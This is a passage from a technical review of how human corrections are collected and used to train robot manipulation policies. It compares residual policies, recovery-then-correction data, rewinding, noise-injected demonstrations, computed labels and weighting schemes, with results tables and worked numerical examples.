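Ai and colleagues found the opposite when they retrained the whole policy on all the data after each round. Four rounds of 25 correction episodes gave higher success than one batch of 100, by 10.0 percentage points on the fridge task and 3.6 on a strawberry-moving task. For a residual policy, several rounds made almost no difference. Success was 19.6% with several rounds and 21.6% with one batch on the fridge task, and 46.8% and 45.2% on the strawberry task. The case for a single batch therefore seems specific to residual policies, and perhaps to updating them in small steps.

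The labels are also easier to get wrong with several rounds. Suppose the base policy holds the fingers 2 cm too high, the first residual policy lowers them by 1.5 cm, and the operator supplies the remaining 0.5 cm. The new label should be 2 cm, measured from the base policy. A label of 0.5 cm would train the residual policy to lower the fingers by only 0.5 cm, undoing most of what it had learned.

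### Residual policies in other studies

*Res-HIL* (2026) describes earlier systems that added a learned correction to a fixed controller. Early versions corrected conventional feedback controllers, and later ones corrected policies cloned from demonstrations. Most of these systems learned by trial and error. Attempts to learn the correction from people have had mixed results.

In the clearest failure, reported by Ai and colleagues, a residual policy trained on take-over corrections did worse than the uncorrected base policy, even though its training data included the original demonstrations, labelled with zero adjustments. On the fridge task, the base policy succeeded 39.6% of the time, the residual policy 19.6%, and a fully retrained policy 90.0%. On the strawberry task, the figures were 53.2%, 46.8% and 92.8%.

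A motion planner produced the corrective movements in both tasks, so unsteady human movement can't explain the result. Ai and colleagues suggest that some corrections needed adjustments too large for the residual policy to learn easily. That would fit the good results of Xu and colleagues, whose handle discouraged large corrections. But the two studies differ in robots, tasks and use of force, and Ai and colleagues didn't test delta corrections.

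Delta corrections don't guarantee success either. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, a person used a SpaceMouse to add adjustments to a running policy in about eight to ten episodes per task. The table gives the number of successes in 12 attempts.

| Task | Base policy | Residual policy imitating the person | Residual policy trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Insert a marker | 3 | 5 | 7 |
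| Stack cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The policy that imitated the corrections succeeded in 11 of 36 attempts, the base policy in 12, and the reward-trained version in 27. The reward-trained version used the human corrections only to learn when to act and which combinations of joint movements to try, then found the adjustments by practising. In one comparison, its typical adjustment was 0.14°, against 0.52° for a policy that imitated the person within the same range of movements. People may have corrected more than the task needed. The imitating policy also had far fewer episodes to learn from than the one in Xu and colleagues' study, and it had no force sensor.

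In *FlowDAgger*, Murray, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a residual policy with the pretrained policy π0.5 on simulated tasks. The residual policy raised success at closing a box from 36% to 69% but lowered success at an assembly task from 64% to 53%. On some tasks, its performance rose and then collapsed during training. It learned smoothly on a door-lock task, where a small, consistent offset was enough. The researchers argue that larger offsets can push the robot outside the range of movements the base policy reliably produces.

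Their own method applies the correction earlier, to the random noise that the base policy turns into an action. For each human action, it works backwards to noise that would have produced that action. A small second network then learns to supply that noise, and the base policy stays unchanged. Across 12 simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate by 25 percentage points. The method keeps the robot close to movements the base policy can already make, which should limit strange behaviour but may also make entirely new movements harder to teach.

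*Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Xu and colleagues' work, supports residual policies on precise insertion tasks. It reports 50 attempts on each of five tasks with plugs and USB connectors. The residual policy averaged a 77.2% success rate, compared with 27.6% for an ordinary imitation policy, 32.4% for retraining and 40.0% for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was unpredictable. It raised the base policy's success rate from 34% to 68% with a simulated USB connector, but lowered it from 68% to 28% with a real two-pin plug.

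Huang and colleagues paused the robot after a failure, collected a short correction, and reshaped the end of the policy's path so that it led smoothly into the human's. On a simulated plug task, the complete method succeeded in 96% of attempts. Leaving out the data from the smoothed join reduced this to 92%, a difference of two attempts in 50. Labeling the states on the policy's original path after the join with adjustments toward the human's path mattered more. These labels alone raised success from 28% to 66%. Because the robot had stopped before the person took over, the experiment provides little evidence about switching control in the middle of a movement.

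### Errors that a small adjustment can't repair

A delta correction works when the policy's plan is sound but the robot is slightly out of position, for example when it lowers a mug 2 cm to the left of the rack. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, shifting the arm 2 cm takes about 20 newtons. Holding it 20 cm from the position the policy commands would take 200 newtons, roughly the weight of 20 kg. Lower stiffness reduces the effort, but the arm then follows the policy's commands less accurately.

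Some errors need a different plan. If the robot drops the mug, picks up the wrong object or passes an obstacle on the wrong side, the policy may continue a sequence that no longer makes sense. An operator could drag the arm back to the dropped mug, but the policy might still move to hang something on the rack. In Xu and colleagues' system, a correction specifies a change in pose and a target force but no gripper command, so it can't reopen a gripper that has closed on nothing.

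In these cases, the operator needs full control, or has to stop the attempt and reset the scene. One set of equipment can support both kinds of correction, as Li and colleagues' two modes show. A reasonable rule is to adjust the policy's movement if its next few steps would succeed after a small shift, and to take over if they wouldn't. Nobody has tested this rule, but it limits take-overs, which add unintended motion, to recoveries too large for a small adjustment. Those take-over corrections probably shouldn't be used to train a small residual policy, because one did poorly in Ai and colleagues' experiments.

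## Shaping the corrective path

After taking full control, the operator still has to choose where to move the robot. Suppose the robot is threading a hanger into a shirt collar and the tip has caught on the outside of the fabric. The operator can free the tip and push it in from there, or pull the hanger back to where the insertion started and try again. Both corrections get the shirt onto the hanger, but the policy learns something different from each.

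In *RaC* (named after recovery and correction), Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the operator should first return the robot to a familiar state. The operator then completes the current sub-task from there and ends the episode.

### What counts as recovery and what as correction

Suppose the operator takes over after t steps and finishes k steps later, and let H be the length of a full demonstration. Hu and colleagues classify the operator's movement by the state in which it ends:

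- It is a recovery segment if the final state lies within the distribution of states that the demonstrations visit between steps 0 and t.
- It is a correction segment if the final state lies within the distribution of states that the demonstrations visit between steps t + 1 and H.

Pulling the hanger back until it hovers above the shirt is recovery, and seating it in the collar is correction. The definition measures progress by step number, which is only roughly right. If the robot at step 300 has got only as far as demonstrators usually get by step 200, moving it to a typical step-250 state counts as recovery even though this advances the task.

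Recoveries are worth recording because they should be easier to learn. An insertion can start with the shirt lying on the table in many ways and the hanger at many points above it, but far fewer positions count as a finished insertion. A return to a starting position therefore needs less precision than an insertion, and the policy should need fewer examples of it. The correction that follows starts where the demonstrations already show what to do, so the new examples reinforce the old ones. An operator who corrects straight from the error, as HG-DAgger allows, demonstrates a new skill in an unusual state, and the policy may get only one or two examples of it.

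### Why the operator returns first and then stops

Operators rarely record recoveries unless asked. Hu and colleagues examined 1% of DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in 3.68% of those episodes and a correction in 16.58%. They therefore have the operator follow every recovery with a correction, so that the data show how to get out of trouble and then make progress.

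The episode ends as soon as the operator completes the sub-task, even if several remain. In shirt hanging, the robot inserts the hanger into the right side of the collar and then the left. If the operator does the right side, the shirt may end up in an arrangement the policy would never produce by itself. Correcting the left side from there would use up the budget on states the policy might not reach. AutoIntervene instead returns control to the policy and lets the attempt continue.

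Stopping early delays practice on the later stages. If the policy completes each of five sub-tasks 80% of the time and every failure ends the episode, it reaches the fifth in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of episodes. Hu and colleagues accept this delay because the later sub-tasks depend on the earlier ones. Shorter episodes probably also mean more scene resets per hour, and a budget measured in recorded frames doesn't count those resets.

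An operator could record recoveries without running a policy, by deliberately putting the robot in a bad position. Hu and colleagues doubt that this works well, because the failures people invent may differ from those the policy produces. But *EgoRecovery* (2026) reports good results from having people stage failures and recover from them while a camera recorded their view. This gave more than ten times as much valid recovery data per operator hour as teleoperating a robot, and robots trained with it recovered better than robots trained only on robot recoveries. The method uses the recordings to teach the intent of a recovery and the robot data to teach the exact movements. Staging is probably safer for obvious failures, such as a dropped object, than for small errors peculiar to one policy.

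### Showing operators where to return

An operator may not remember which states the demonstrations covered, so Hu and colleagues built a visual guide. An image-segmentation model tracks the grippers in the overhead camera's recordings of the original demonstrations, and the software counts how often a gripper visited each part of the image. During corrections, the operator sees these counts as a heatmap over the live view. When the robot fails to scoop up a burger with a spatula, for example, the operator moves the gripper back to the area marked for that stage and tries again.

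The heatmap shows only the grippers' positions as seen from above, so it can't reveal when a gripper over a well-visited spot is at the wrong height or holding the spatula at the wrong angle. The study's ablations test the two rules but not the heatmap, so the heatmap's contribution is unknown.

*UniIntervene* automates the choice of which state a correction should aim for. A low value estimate indicates that an attempt is going badly but doesn't identify a good target, so the system stores each state where an intervention happened, paired with a high-value state reached later in the same attempt. When a new failure resembles a stored one, a separately trained policy steers the robot toward the paired state. That state is more likely to be reachable than an arbitrary past state because an earlier attempt reached it from a similar failure.

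### Results on long tasks

Hu and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot with three real tasks: hanging a shirt, sealing the lid of an airtight container, and packing a burger into a takeaway box. Each has five to seven sub-tasks. They began with full demonstrations, then added rounds of corrections and retrained on all the data after each round. They also added the policy's unaided successes to the data, and these did not count toward the operator's budget.

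For shirt hanging, they compared their result with two systems from other groups, ALOHA Unleashed and GR-3.

| System | Training data | Success at hanging a shirt |
|---|---|---|
| RaC | 5 hours of demonstrations, recoveries and corrections | 78.3% |
| ALOHA Unleashed | about 89 hours of demonstrations | 75.0% |
| GR-3 | 116 hours of demonstrations, plus vision-language data | about 63.6% |

This is a loose comparison because the robots and policies differ. The 89 hours assume one minute for each of 5,345 demonstrations and exclude another 3,313 demonstrations of a harder version of the task, which that policy also trained on. The 63.6% is an estimate from bar heights in a diagram, because the GR-3 report gives average progress, not the rate of complete success. GR-3's robot also had to turn its base to reach the rack. RaC succeeded in 47 of 60 attempts, so its true success rate could be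 anywhere from about 66% to 87%. The table therefore supports the claim that RaC performs similarly with much less data, but not that it performs better.

The comparisons on the same robot are more informative. In shirt hanging, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as collecting more full demonstrations. It also consistently outperformed HG-DAgger-style corrections, which did better than full demonstrations for the same amount of human data. Full demonstrations took too many resources to scale up on the other two real tasks. A factor of two is a more realistic guide to what a team might save than the factor of 18 between 5 and 89 hours. Neither figure includes the time an operator spends watching the policy.

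### Testing the two rules

The ablations used a simulated task in which two arms assemble blocks and sockets. When operators could correct as they liked, they recorded between three and ten frames of correction for every frame of recovery, and the share of recovery fell sharply in later rounds. When told to recover first, they recorded between one and two frames of correction per frame of recovery. Since this simple instruction changed what operators did, other rules about the corrective path may also work.

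Hu and colleagues tested the rule about stopping by comparing two versions that both let operators correct as they liked. For the same amount of data, the policy improved faster when the episode ended after the intervention than when the policy carried on. They think the continued attempts filled the data with states that the person and the policy reached together but the policy rarely reaches alone.

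This evidence comes from one simulated task. The frame counts show that the instruction to recover before correcting changed the data, but not that a balanced mixture improves the policy. HG-DAgger lacks both rules, so the comparison with it can't separate their effects. It is also unclear whether a 1:1 ratio of recovery to correction frames is better than, for example, 2:1 or 1:2.

### What retries can add

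A policy that can recover gets to try again. If each attempt at a sub-task succeeds with probability p, and the policy always manages to return to a good starting state, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.5 and n = 3, this is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Three even chances give a success rate of 87.5%.

The effect is larger over a long task. A policy that completes each of five sub-tasks 80% of the time finishes the whole task in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of attempts. One retry per sub-task raises the success rate of each sub-task to 1 − 0.2², or 96%, and that of the whole task to 0.96⁵, or 82%.

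Recovery can also fail. If the policy gets back to a good state after only 80% of its failures, the chance of failing and then recovering is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the success rate over three attempts is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4² × 0.5 = 78%.

The formula also holds only if attempts are independent, and they aren't if the cause of the failure is still there. Suppose the policy succeeds 90% of the time from half of the starting positions and 10% of the time from the other half. The average is still 50%, but at least one of three attempts succeeds 99.9% of the time from the easy positions and only 27.1% from the hard ones, or 63.5% overall. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv et al., 2025) reports persistent failures like these in policies that, even after training on corrections, misjudged how a mug was turned or how deep the gripper had gone over a cup. A robot that misreads the mug once will probably misread it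 again from the same viewpoint.

Two other things can make attempts less independent. A deterministic policy that returns to exactly the same state will repeat the same mistake, whereas a generative policy at least draws new noise. A failed attempt can also leave the scene worse, for instance by crumpling the collar.

Hu and colleagues looked for the effect by counting recoveries in successful attempts. Across training rounds, the policies' success rates rose roughly linearly with their average number of recoveries. They compare this to language models that do better when they reason longer. But the later policies had also trained on more corrections, which could have improved their first attempts. A more direct test would be to run one policy twice from the same starting positions, once as normal and once stopping each attempt at the first recovery.

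### The price of learning to go back

Recovery segments contain actions that undo progress, and the policy learns to copy them. Suppose the hanger is at the collar, and it moves forward 1 cm per step in the demonstrations but back 1 cm per step in the recoveries. If the camera images look alike and there are as many forward actions as backward ones, a policy trained with squared error averages them to zero and the hanger stays still. Hu and colleagues use a large generative policy partly because the data contain such varied behaviour.

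A generative policy does not average the two actions, but it might still pull out a hanger that was going in properly, or keep switching between inserting and withdrawing. This should be less likely if the operator starts a recovery only when the error is visible to the cameras, because the policy can then use the images to tell the two situations apart. However, the operator has to wait longer, and some errors are easier to fix early.

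Retries take time as well. With p = 0.5 and up to three attempts, the robot averages 1.75 attempts and 0.75 recoveries. If an attempt takes 10 seconds and a recovery takes 4, the average total is 20.5 seconds, about twice as long as a single attempt. In the simulated task, successful runs were longest for RaC, then for HG-DAgger, then for full demonstrations. The extra time matters on a production line, but much less where a failure means a person has to come and help.

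### Rewinding before the operator acts

Moving the arm back is not always enough. If a robot tips over a cup of marbles, the operator can't reasonably demonstrate a movement that puts the marbles back. In ARMADA, software returns the robot to an earlier point in the attempt while a person restores the scene, and the operator takes over from there.

The system chooses how far to go back with a failure detector. The detector compares the attempt so far with the demonstrations and computes an index λ, which is low when the two match well. When it signals a failure at time t₀, the robot returns to the latest time t for which

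λ(t) ≤ 0.2 · λ(t₀).

If the index was 0.50 at the failure, the robot goes back to the last moment when the index was 0.10 or less. The rewind is short after a sudden failure and longer after one that developed slowly. In Zhu and colleagues' study of the two-handed robot, the operator instead chose how far to rewind, up to five seconds.

Yu and colleagues tested this on pouring marbles, hanging a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel, starting from 50 demonstrations per task. After two rounds of further training, the success rate had risen by 25.9% on average, more than four times the gain from Sirius. Sirius is an earlier method in which a person watches throughout and training gives extra weight to interventions. It hardly helped with the mug or the towel. A dropped mug tends to land on its side, and even an operator finds it hard to pick up and hang from there.

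Because the two systems also differ in other ways, such as who detects the failure, Yu and colleagues trained with and without rewinding. The gains were noticeably smaller without it. Rewinding initially increased human intervention, but over the two rounds the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. A person still has to reset the scene each time, and the researchers describe the arrangement as a practical but temporary solution.

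Because software makes the return, the operator's data begins with the correction. The policy gets a good demonstration of the sub-task but few examples of how to back out of an error. *CARE* (2026) suggests that this matters. In simulation, it compared corrective trajectories with automatic rollback to the end of the previous stage, using the same amount of extra training data for each. Rollback helped a little, and corrective trajectories helped much more. The paper's explanation is that rollback reduces the accumulated error but doesn't teach the policy what to do in the state where it failed. This objection applies less to RaC, where the operator demonstrates the return and the policy learns it.

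*RoboRecover* (2026) adds that one policy can recover from a state that is difficult for another. A policy's failure therefore doesn't show that the state is unrecoverable, and an operator may be able to correct from it directly.

An automatic return also has to be physically safe. *Rewind-IL* (2026) moves the robot straight to a stored arm position, which worked because its tasks had no obstacles in the way. For a cluttered workspace, it suggests retracing the robot's recent movements or using a motion planner. It also deletes any queued actions so that the robot doesn't resume the failed plan after reaching the safe position.

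### Adding noise to a demonstration

An operator correcting a policy has to wait for it to fail. Another approach is to disturb the robot while a person demonstrates, so that the demonstration includes recoveries. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the person's commands. If the person commands 10 mm forward, the robot might move 8 mm forward and 2 mm to the left, and the next command has to correct the difference. The policy trains on the person's commands without the noise.

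The noise should resemble the errors the trained policy will make. With too little, the robot never leaves the usual path, and with too much, the data fill up with states the policy won't reach. DART trains a preliminary policy π and compares its actions with the person's actions π\* at each recorded state s:

Σ̂ = average of (π(s) − π\*(s))(π(s) − π\*(s))ᵀ.

The matrix Σ̂ describes how large the errors are in each direction. DART then rescales it to match α, the designer's guess at the total squared error of the final policy over an attempt of T steps:

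Σ = α / (T · tr Σ̂) · Σ̂,

where tr Σ̂ is the sum of the variances. Suppose the preliminary policy typically errs by 4 mm sideways and 1 mm vertically, with no correlation between the two. The variances are 16 and 1. If the designer expects the final policy to have half the squared error, the noise gets variances of 8 and 0.5, and typical disturbances are 2.8 mm sideways and 0.7 mm vertically. The person then demonstrates with this noise, a new policy trains on all the data, and the cycle repeats.

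Four people used the method to teach a Toyota robot to push clutter aside and grasp an object. The resulting policies performed 62% better on average than those from ordinary behaviour cloning. During data collection in a simulated walking-humanoid task, the noise reduced the supervisor's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies DAgger ran earned 80% less than the supervisor. On a real robot, that difference could mean far fewer falls and collisions.

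The theory behind DART assumes that the noise doesn't change how the supervisor acts, and Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for people. Someone steering a robot that keeps moving off course may overcorrect, much as Kelly and colleagues feared for drivers who share control with a policy. Noise also doesn't help if the policy can represent the supervisor perfectly and has enough data, though that is unlikely in practice.

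### Learning which errors to provoke

Random noise pushes the robot as readily in directions that hardly matter as in those that do. When a robot is moving a cube, for example, a slight twist about the vertical axis makes the operator correct an error that has almost no effect on success. In *Robotic Data Inoculation*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced the noise with a learned disturbance that targets the mistakes a policy would make.

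They also see a weakness in take-over corrections. An operator who takes over soon steers the robot away from the states the policy reaches, so only the first few steps correct the policy's mistakes directly. If the disturbances continue throughout a demonstration, the operator keeps making corrections until the end.

The operator steers the arm with a SpaceMouse, and a residual policy receives the camera images, the robot's position and the operator's command a. It outputs a disturbance Δ, and the robot executes

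ã = a + αΔ,

where each component of Δ lies between −1 and 1, so that α limits how far the robot can depart from the command. The residual policy chooses a new disturbance only every half-second. In early experiments, people couldn't react to faster changes.

The residual policy trains by reinforcement learning while the operator works, and it is rewarded for completing the task, not for causing errors. Li and colleagues give two reasons why this still leads to useful corrections. At first, the value estimates are poor, so the disturbances push the robot into bad states. Later, the residual policy is learning from the same data and toward the same goal as the final policy the researchers want, so its remaining errors should be similar to that policy's. As training continued, the disturbances shrank and began to help. Operators initially succeeded less often with the disturbances than without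 them, caught up about a quarter of the way through, and ended with a higher success rate.

The researchers tested the method on three tasks that require precision: pushing a USB-C cable through a hole barely larger than the cable, balancing two cubes on a third, and removing a keycap from a keyboard. For comparison, operators collected clean demonstrations and demonstrations with random noise of up to 1.5 or 3 mm, depending on the task. The researchers trained policies both by behaviour cloning and by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data and, in this study, picks the best of four proposed actions.

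| Task and training method | Clean demonstrations | Random noise | Learned disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable, cloning | 37% | 48% | 66% |
| Cable, reinforcement learning | 35% | 56% | 67% |
| Cubes, cloning | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Cubes, reinforcement learning | 42% | 42% | 59% |
| Keycap, cloning | 63% | 69% | 72% |
| Keycap, reinforcement learning | 81% | 67% | 84% |

Three operators repeated the whole collection nine times for the cubes and five times for each of the other tasks, and each resulting policy was tested 20 times. The results therefore include variation between collection sessions, which many studies of corrections leave out. With cloning, the gain over clean demonstrations is about four standard errors for the cable and 2.4 for the cubes. The gain over random noise is less certain, at about 1.8 standard errors for the cable and 1.7 for the cubes. For the keycap, the differences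 with cloning are small enough to be due to chance.

Li and colleagues located the corrections by measuring how far the operator's commands moved against each disturbance over the following half-second. In the cube task, most of the correction under learned disturbances came while the robot was placing and releasing the cubes, when nearly all failures occur. Under random noise, much of it came while the arm was retreating, when little can go wrong.

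This fits the idea that the learned disturbances imitate the policy's mistakes, but the study doesn't directly compare the disturbances with those mistakes. It also doesn't compare this method with take-over corrections, so we can't tell whether an hour of these demonstrations is more useful than an hour of RaC. The operator has to steer the whole time, and the disturbances are close to random at the start of each collection.

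### Computing corrections from demonstrations

It is possible to produce corrective labels with no operator at all. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CCIL*, first train a model f̂(s, a) to predict how the state changes when the robot takes action a in state s. For each demonstrated state s\* and action a\*, they then look for a nearby state s′ from which the same action would bring the robot to s\*:

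s′ + f̂(s′, a\*) = s\*.

The method adds the pair (s′, a\*) to the training data. Suppose a gripper moves right until it is above a hole and then goes down 1 cm per step. At the corner of this path, the demonstrated action is "down 1 cm". Solving the equation gives a state 1 cm above the corner, which the demonstration never visited, and the label there is also "down 1 cm". A policy that arrives too high now has an example of how to return to the path. A variant changes the demonstrated action slightly and finds a state from which the changed action leads to the next demonstrated state.

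The labels are only as good as the model, and the model has never seen s′. Ke and colleagues therefore assume that the physics is locally smooth, so that a small change in the state causes only a small change in the resulting movement. If shifting the state by a distance d changes the movement by at most K₁d in reality and K₂d in the model, the error of the model's prediction at s′ is at most

ε + (K₁ + K₂) · ‖s′ − s\*‖,

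where ε is the model's error at the demonstrated point. With ε = 0.1 mm, K₁ + K₂ = 0.2 and a distance of 5 mm, the error is at most 1.1 mm. On a simulated pendulum, where the researchers could calculate the true motion, the average error was 0.024, within the theoretical limit of 0.065. Across 14 simulated tasks, the method did best on ten and was about as good as behaviour cloning on the others.

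The smoothness assumption fails at contact. When a gripper closes on a coin, a sideways shift of 1 mm can decide whether it holds the coin or pushes it away. The same "lift" command then raises the coin only if the gripper holds it. If K₁ + K₂ were 10 near the coin, the limit at a distance of 5 mm would be 50.1 mm, which is too large to be useful.

*Data Efficient Behavior Cloning for Fine Manipulation via Continuity-based Corrective Labels* (Deshpande, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters on a real robot that picks up small objects with chopsticks. Each policy had 48 test attempts.

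| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Cloning with computed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a 1 cm cube | 100 | 23% | 83% |
| Insert a small gear | 100 | 58% | 72% |
| Grasp a coin | 200 | 17% | 48% |

The gains for the cube and the coin are statistically significant, but the gain for the gear could be due to chance. The benefit shrank with more demonstrations. The robot got object positions directly from a motion-capture system, and the researchers leave camera images for future work.

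Much of the gain depended on discarding labels. Deshpande and colleagues estimated each label's error by multiplying the model's local sensitivity by the label's distance from the demonstration, and rejected the labels with the highest estimates. When they kept all the labels for the cube, the policy did about as well as plain cloning or worse. Training on the labels from free movement through the air raised the success rate, while training on those from around the cube lowered it. Keeping only the labels with the smallest estimated errors didn't work well, because they lie so close to the demonstrations that they add little.

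Computed labels can therefore help the chopsticks reach the cube in the right place, but a person still has to show how to recover from a poor grip.

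## Training on the corrections and checking the result

After an operator records corrections, the designer has to decide which frames to train on, how much weight to give each, and how closely the policy should copy them. These choices can matter as much as the corrections themselves. With 50 new episodes per task, Xu and colleagues' policies performed much better or much worse than the base policy, depending largely on the training method.

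### Which frames to keep

HG-DAgger adds only the stretches in which the operator was in control, but attempts in which the policy succeeded unaided are worth keeping too. In *FlowCorrect*, Welte, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained base policies for four tabletop tasks on eight demonstrations each. They then recorded ten corrected attempts for each failure they chose to fix, along with five unaided successes. Retraining the whole policy on the corrections alone lowered its average success rate over a grid of 30 object positions from 49.8% to 36.7%. The rate rose to 57.5% when they included the unaided successes, which contained no new skill but kept the old behaviour in the training data.

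The policy's actions just before an intervention are poor training examples because they probably led to the problem. Xu and colleagues got worse results when they gave extra weight to those frames, and Spencer and colleagues labelled the last 15 steps before each intervention as bad. But a fixed cut-off assumes that operators always take the same time to react.

In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 100 videos of robot failures to test how consistently operators time their interventions. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over ten frames, or a third of a second. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. If the designer discards only the last second before each takeover and the operator reacted three seconds late, two seconds of bad commands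 stay in the data. It is safer to discard everything the policy did before a takeover and take examples of its good behaviour from unaided successes. This also discards some good actions, but the robot can usually produce more of those easily.

The operator's first actions after a takeover may also be poor training data. In *ROVE* (2026), operators wearing motion-capture equipment controlled a humanoid robot, and even skilled ones often hesitated or pulled the robot's hand back while they adjusted to its pose. The researchers therefore divide each episode into the policy's own run, an adaptation stage, and a recovery stage that starts once the operator is making real progress. On both tasks, HG-DAgger, which copied every human action, produced hesitant policies that did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

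### Giving 5% of the data half the weight

Corrections are usually a small part of the dataset, so they may barely affect a policy trained on all frames equally. Intervention Weighted Regression (Mandlekar and colleagues, 2020) gives corrective segments more weight. Sirius (Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses interventions to estimate how much the person trusted the robot, and weights the training samples accordingly.

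A simple way to raise the weight of the corrections is to draw half of every training batch from them, as *BEE* does. Suppose 5,000 of a dataset's 100,000 frames are corrections. The chance of drawing a particular correction frame is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. For a particular non-correction frame, it is 0.5/95,000, or 1 in 190,000. Each correction frame therefore counts 19 times as much as each non-correction frame.

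That factor also applies to the operator's mistakes. If the operator hesitates for one second at 30 frames per second, those 30 frames have as much influence as 570 ordinary ones, or 19 seconds of normal operation. With 256 frames per batch and 10,000 training steps, the policy trains on each correction frame about 256 times and on each other frame about 13 times. This repetition makes it easier for the policy to memorise the operator's quirks.

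Unequal weights also reduce the amount of independent evidence in the data. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each frame. With weights of 19 and 1, it comes to 19,000 frames out of 100,000. (Consecutive frames resemble each other, so the true figure is lower under either weighting.)

When corrections and demonstrations conflict, extra weight can also change which action the policy learns, as in the earlier example of the arm and the post.

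A smaller share is a reasonable starting point. If corrections make up 20% of each batch, each correction frame counts about five times as much as any other frame. The designer can then raise the share and watch whether the targeted failures improve faster than the old behaviour gets worse.

### Allowing for error in the recorded action

Weighting changes how much a correction counts, but the policy still learns to reproduce the exact command. CLIC, the method in *From Action Labels to Sets*, instead trains the policy to choose from a set of acceptable actions. For a take-over correction, the set is a ball centred on the person's action a_H, with radius

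(1 − ε) · ‖a_H − a_R‖,

where a_R is the robot's action and ε is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot moves 0 mm to the right, the person moves it 10 mm, and ε is 0.5. The radius is 5 mm, so anything from 5 to 15 mm is acceptable. If the policy later chooses 6 mm in a similar state and the person corrects it to 9 mm, the new radius is 1.5 mm and the acceptable range narrows to between 7.5 and 10.5 mm.

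The training target starts from the policy's current action probabilities and lowers the probabilities of actions that fit the set poorly. Actions inside the set keep roughly the same probabilities relative to each other, which should limit unnecessary changes to the policy.

The researchers tested CLIC with a scripted teacher on four simulated tasks. With accurate corrections, it succeeded 97.4% of the time, about the same as a diffusion policy at 96.0%. When they added random noise to the corrections, CLIC fell to 93.3% and the diffusion policy to 34.0%. The noise grew with the size of the correction, and so does the range of actions CLIC treats as acceptable, so the test suits the method. Human errors may follow a different pattern.

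The shape of the set has to match the feedback. If a correction shows which way to move but not how far, the right action may lie outside the ball. With such feedback, a version of CLIC that accepts a cone of actions in the indicated direction averaged 93.3%, while the ball version failed completely.

*BEE* allows for error differently in each direction of movement. It keeps a large pretrained policy frozen and trains a residual policy by reinforcement learning. A separate model learns from past interventions how a person would change the frozen policy's proposed action, and how much people's changes vary in each dimension i. The residual policy must satisfy

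(1/D) · Σᵢ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ 0.3,

where D is the number of dimensions, a is the policy's action, â is the predicted human correction, and σᵢ is the predicted spread.

Suppose an action has two dimensions, and corrections vary by 1 mm sideways and 3 mm vertically. If the policy departs from the predicted correction in only one dimension, it can move up to 0.8 mm sideways or 2.3 mm vertically. The less the operators agree in a dimension, the further the policy can move from their corrections to find a better action. In corrections of a phone-charging task, the spread varied about threefold across the arm's seven joints.

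Across three real tasks and one simulated task, the method averaged 91.2% success, compared with 38.8% for the base policy and 57.5% for RLT, another reinforcement learning method that uses interventions. On phone charging, it raised success from the base policy's 90.0% to 100%, while plain imitation of the corrections lowered it to 63.3%. Each phone-charging figure comes from 60 attempts, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance variation in testing.

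Consistent corrections can still be wrong. If an operator always jerks the arm to the left at takeover, the limit would tighten around the jerk. The researchers also note that the predicted spread is less reliable where corrections are sparse.

### Allowing for interventions of uneven quality

Zhang and colleagues designed GAINS to handle inconsistently timed interventions. The robot is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +10 for success and −1 for the step just before an intervention. Because operators step in at different moments, the same action is sometimes penalized and sometimes not. GAINS learns the distribution of these outcomes, whereas an ordinary critic averages them.

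GAINS then compares several possible actions by the lower part of their return distributions. Suppose one action returns 10 in 70% of cases and −1 in the other 30%, while another always returns 6. The first has the higher average, 6.7, but its worst 70% of outcomes average (0.3 × (−1) + 0.4 × 10)/0.7, or about 5.3, so GAINS picks the second.

GAINS reached 94% success on a simulated box-arranging task. The researchers report this as 44% better than RLIF, an earlier method that learns from intervention signals, and 75% better than Sirius. People decided when to intervene, but trained programs supplied the corrective movements. For the two harder tasks, where GAINS had its clear advantage, the researchers had trained those programs using GAINS itself, which might favour it over the other methods.

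Handling inconsistent timing accounts for only part of the gain. Removing the cautious choice of actions lowered success by 13.4%, and removing a change that lets the rare success reward have its full effect on training lowered it by 30.7%.

*ROVE* uses a learned value function to select which parts of an intervention are worth copying. Each step has a reward of −1, and a failed autonomous attempt and the end of an adaptation stage each carry a penalty of 500. A state 40 steps from success therefore has a return of −40, but if a failure or an adaptation stage still lies ahead, the return is at least 500 lower.

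Similar states can lead to either result. If returns of −40 and −540 are equally common, their average is −290, which makes the state look nearly hopeless even though a good recovery is possible. The method instead uses an expectile, which gives more weight to outcomes better than the estimate. If better outcomes count nine times as much as worse ones, the estimate is −90.

The value function then estimates how much each action chunk improves the robot's expected outcome, and the best 30% are labeled good. The policy trains on all the chunks with their labels, and at run time it favors actions like the good ones. Over three rounds of data collection, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% for erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread into a toaster.

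With one set of training settings, moving the penalty from the end of the adaptation stage to the moment of takeover lowered success on the whiteboard from 65% to 50%. The drop was only from 13 successes to 10, with 20 attempts each, so it is weak evidence for marking the boundary carefully.

| Method | What it treats as unreliable | What it uses instead of exact copying | Needs a reward signal? |
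|---|---|---|---|
| CLIC | The exact action | A set of acceptable actions | No |
| BEE | Directions in which corrections vary | Limits that tighten where corrections agree | Yes |
| GAINS | The timing of interventions | A distribution of outcomes for each action | Yes |
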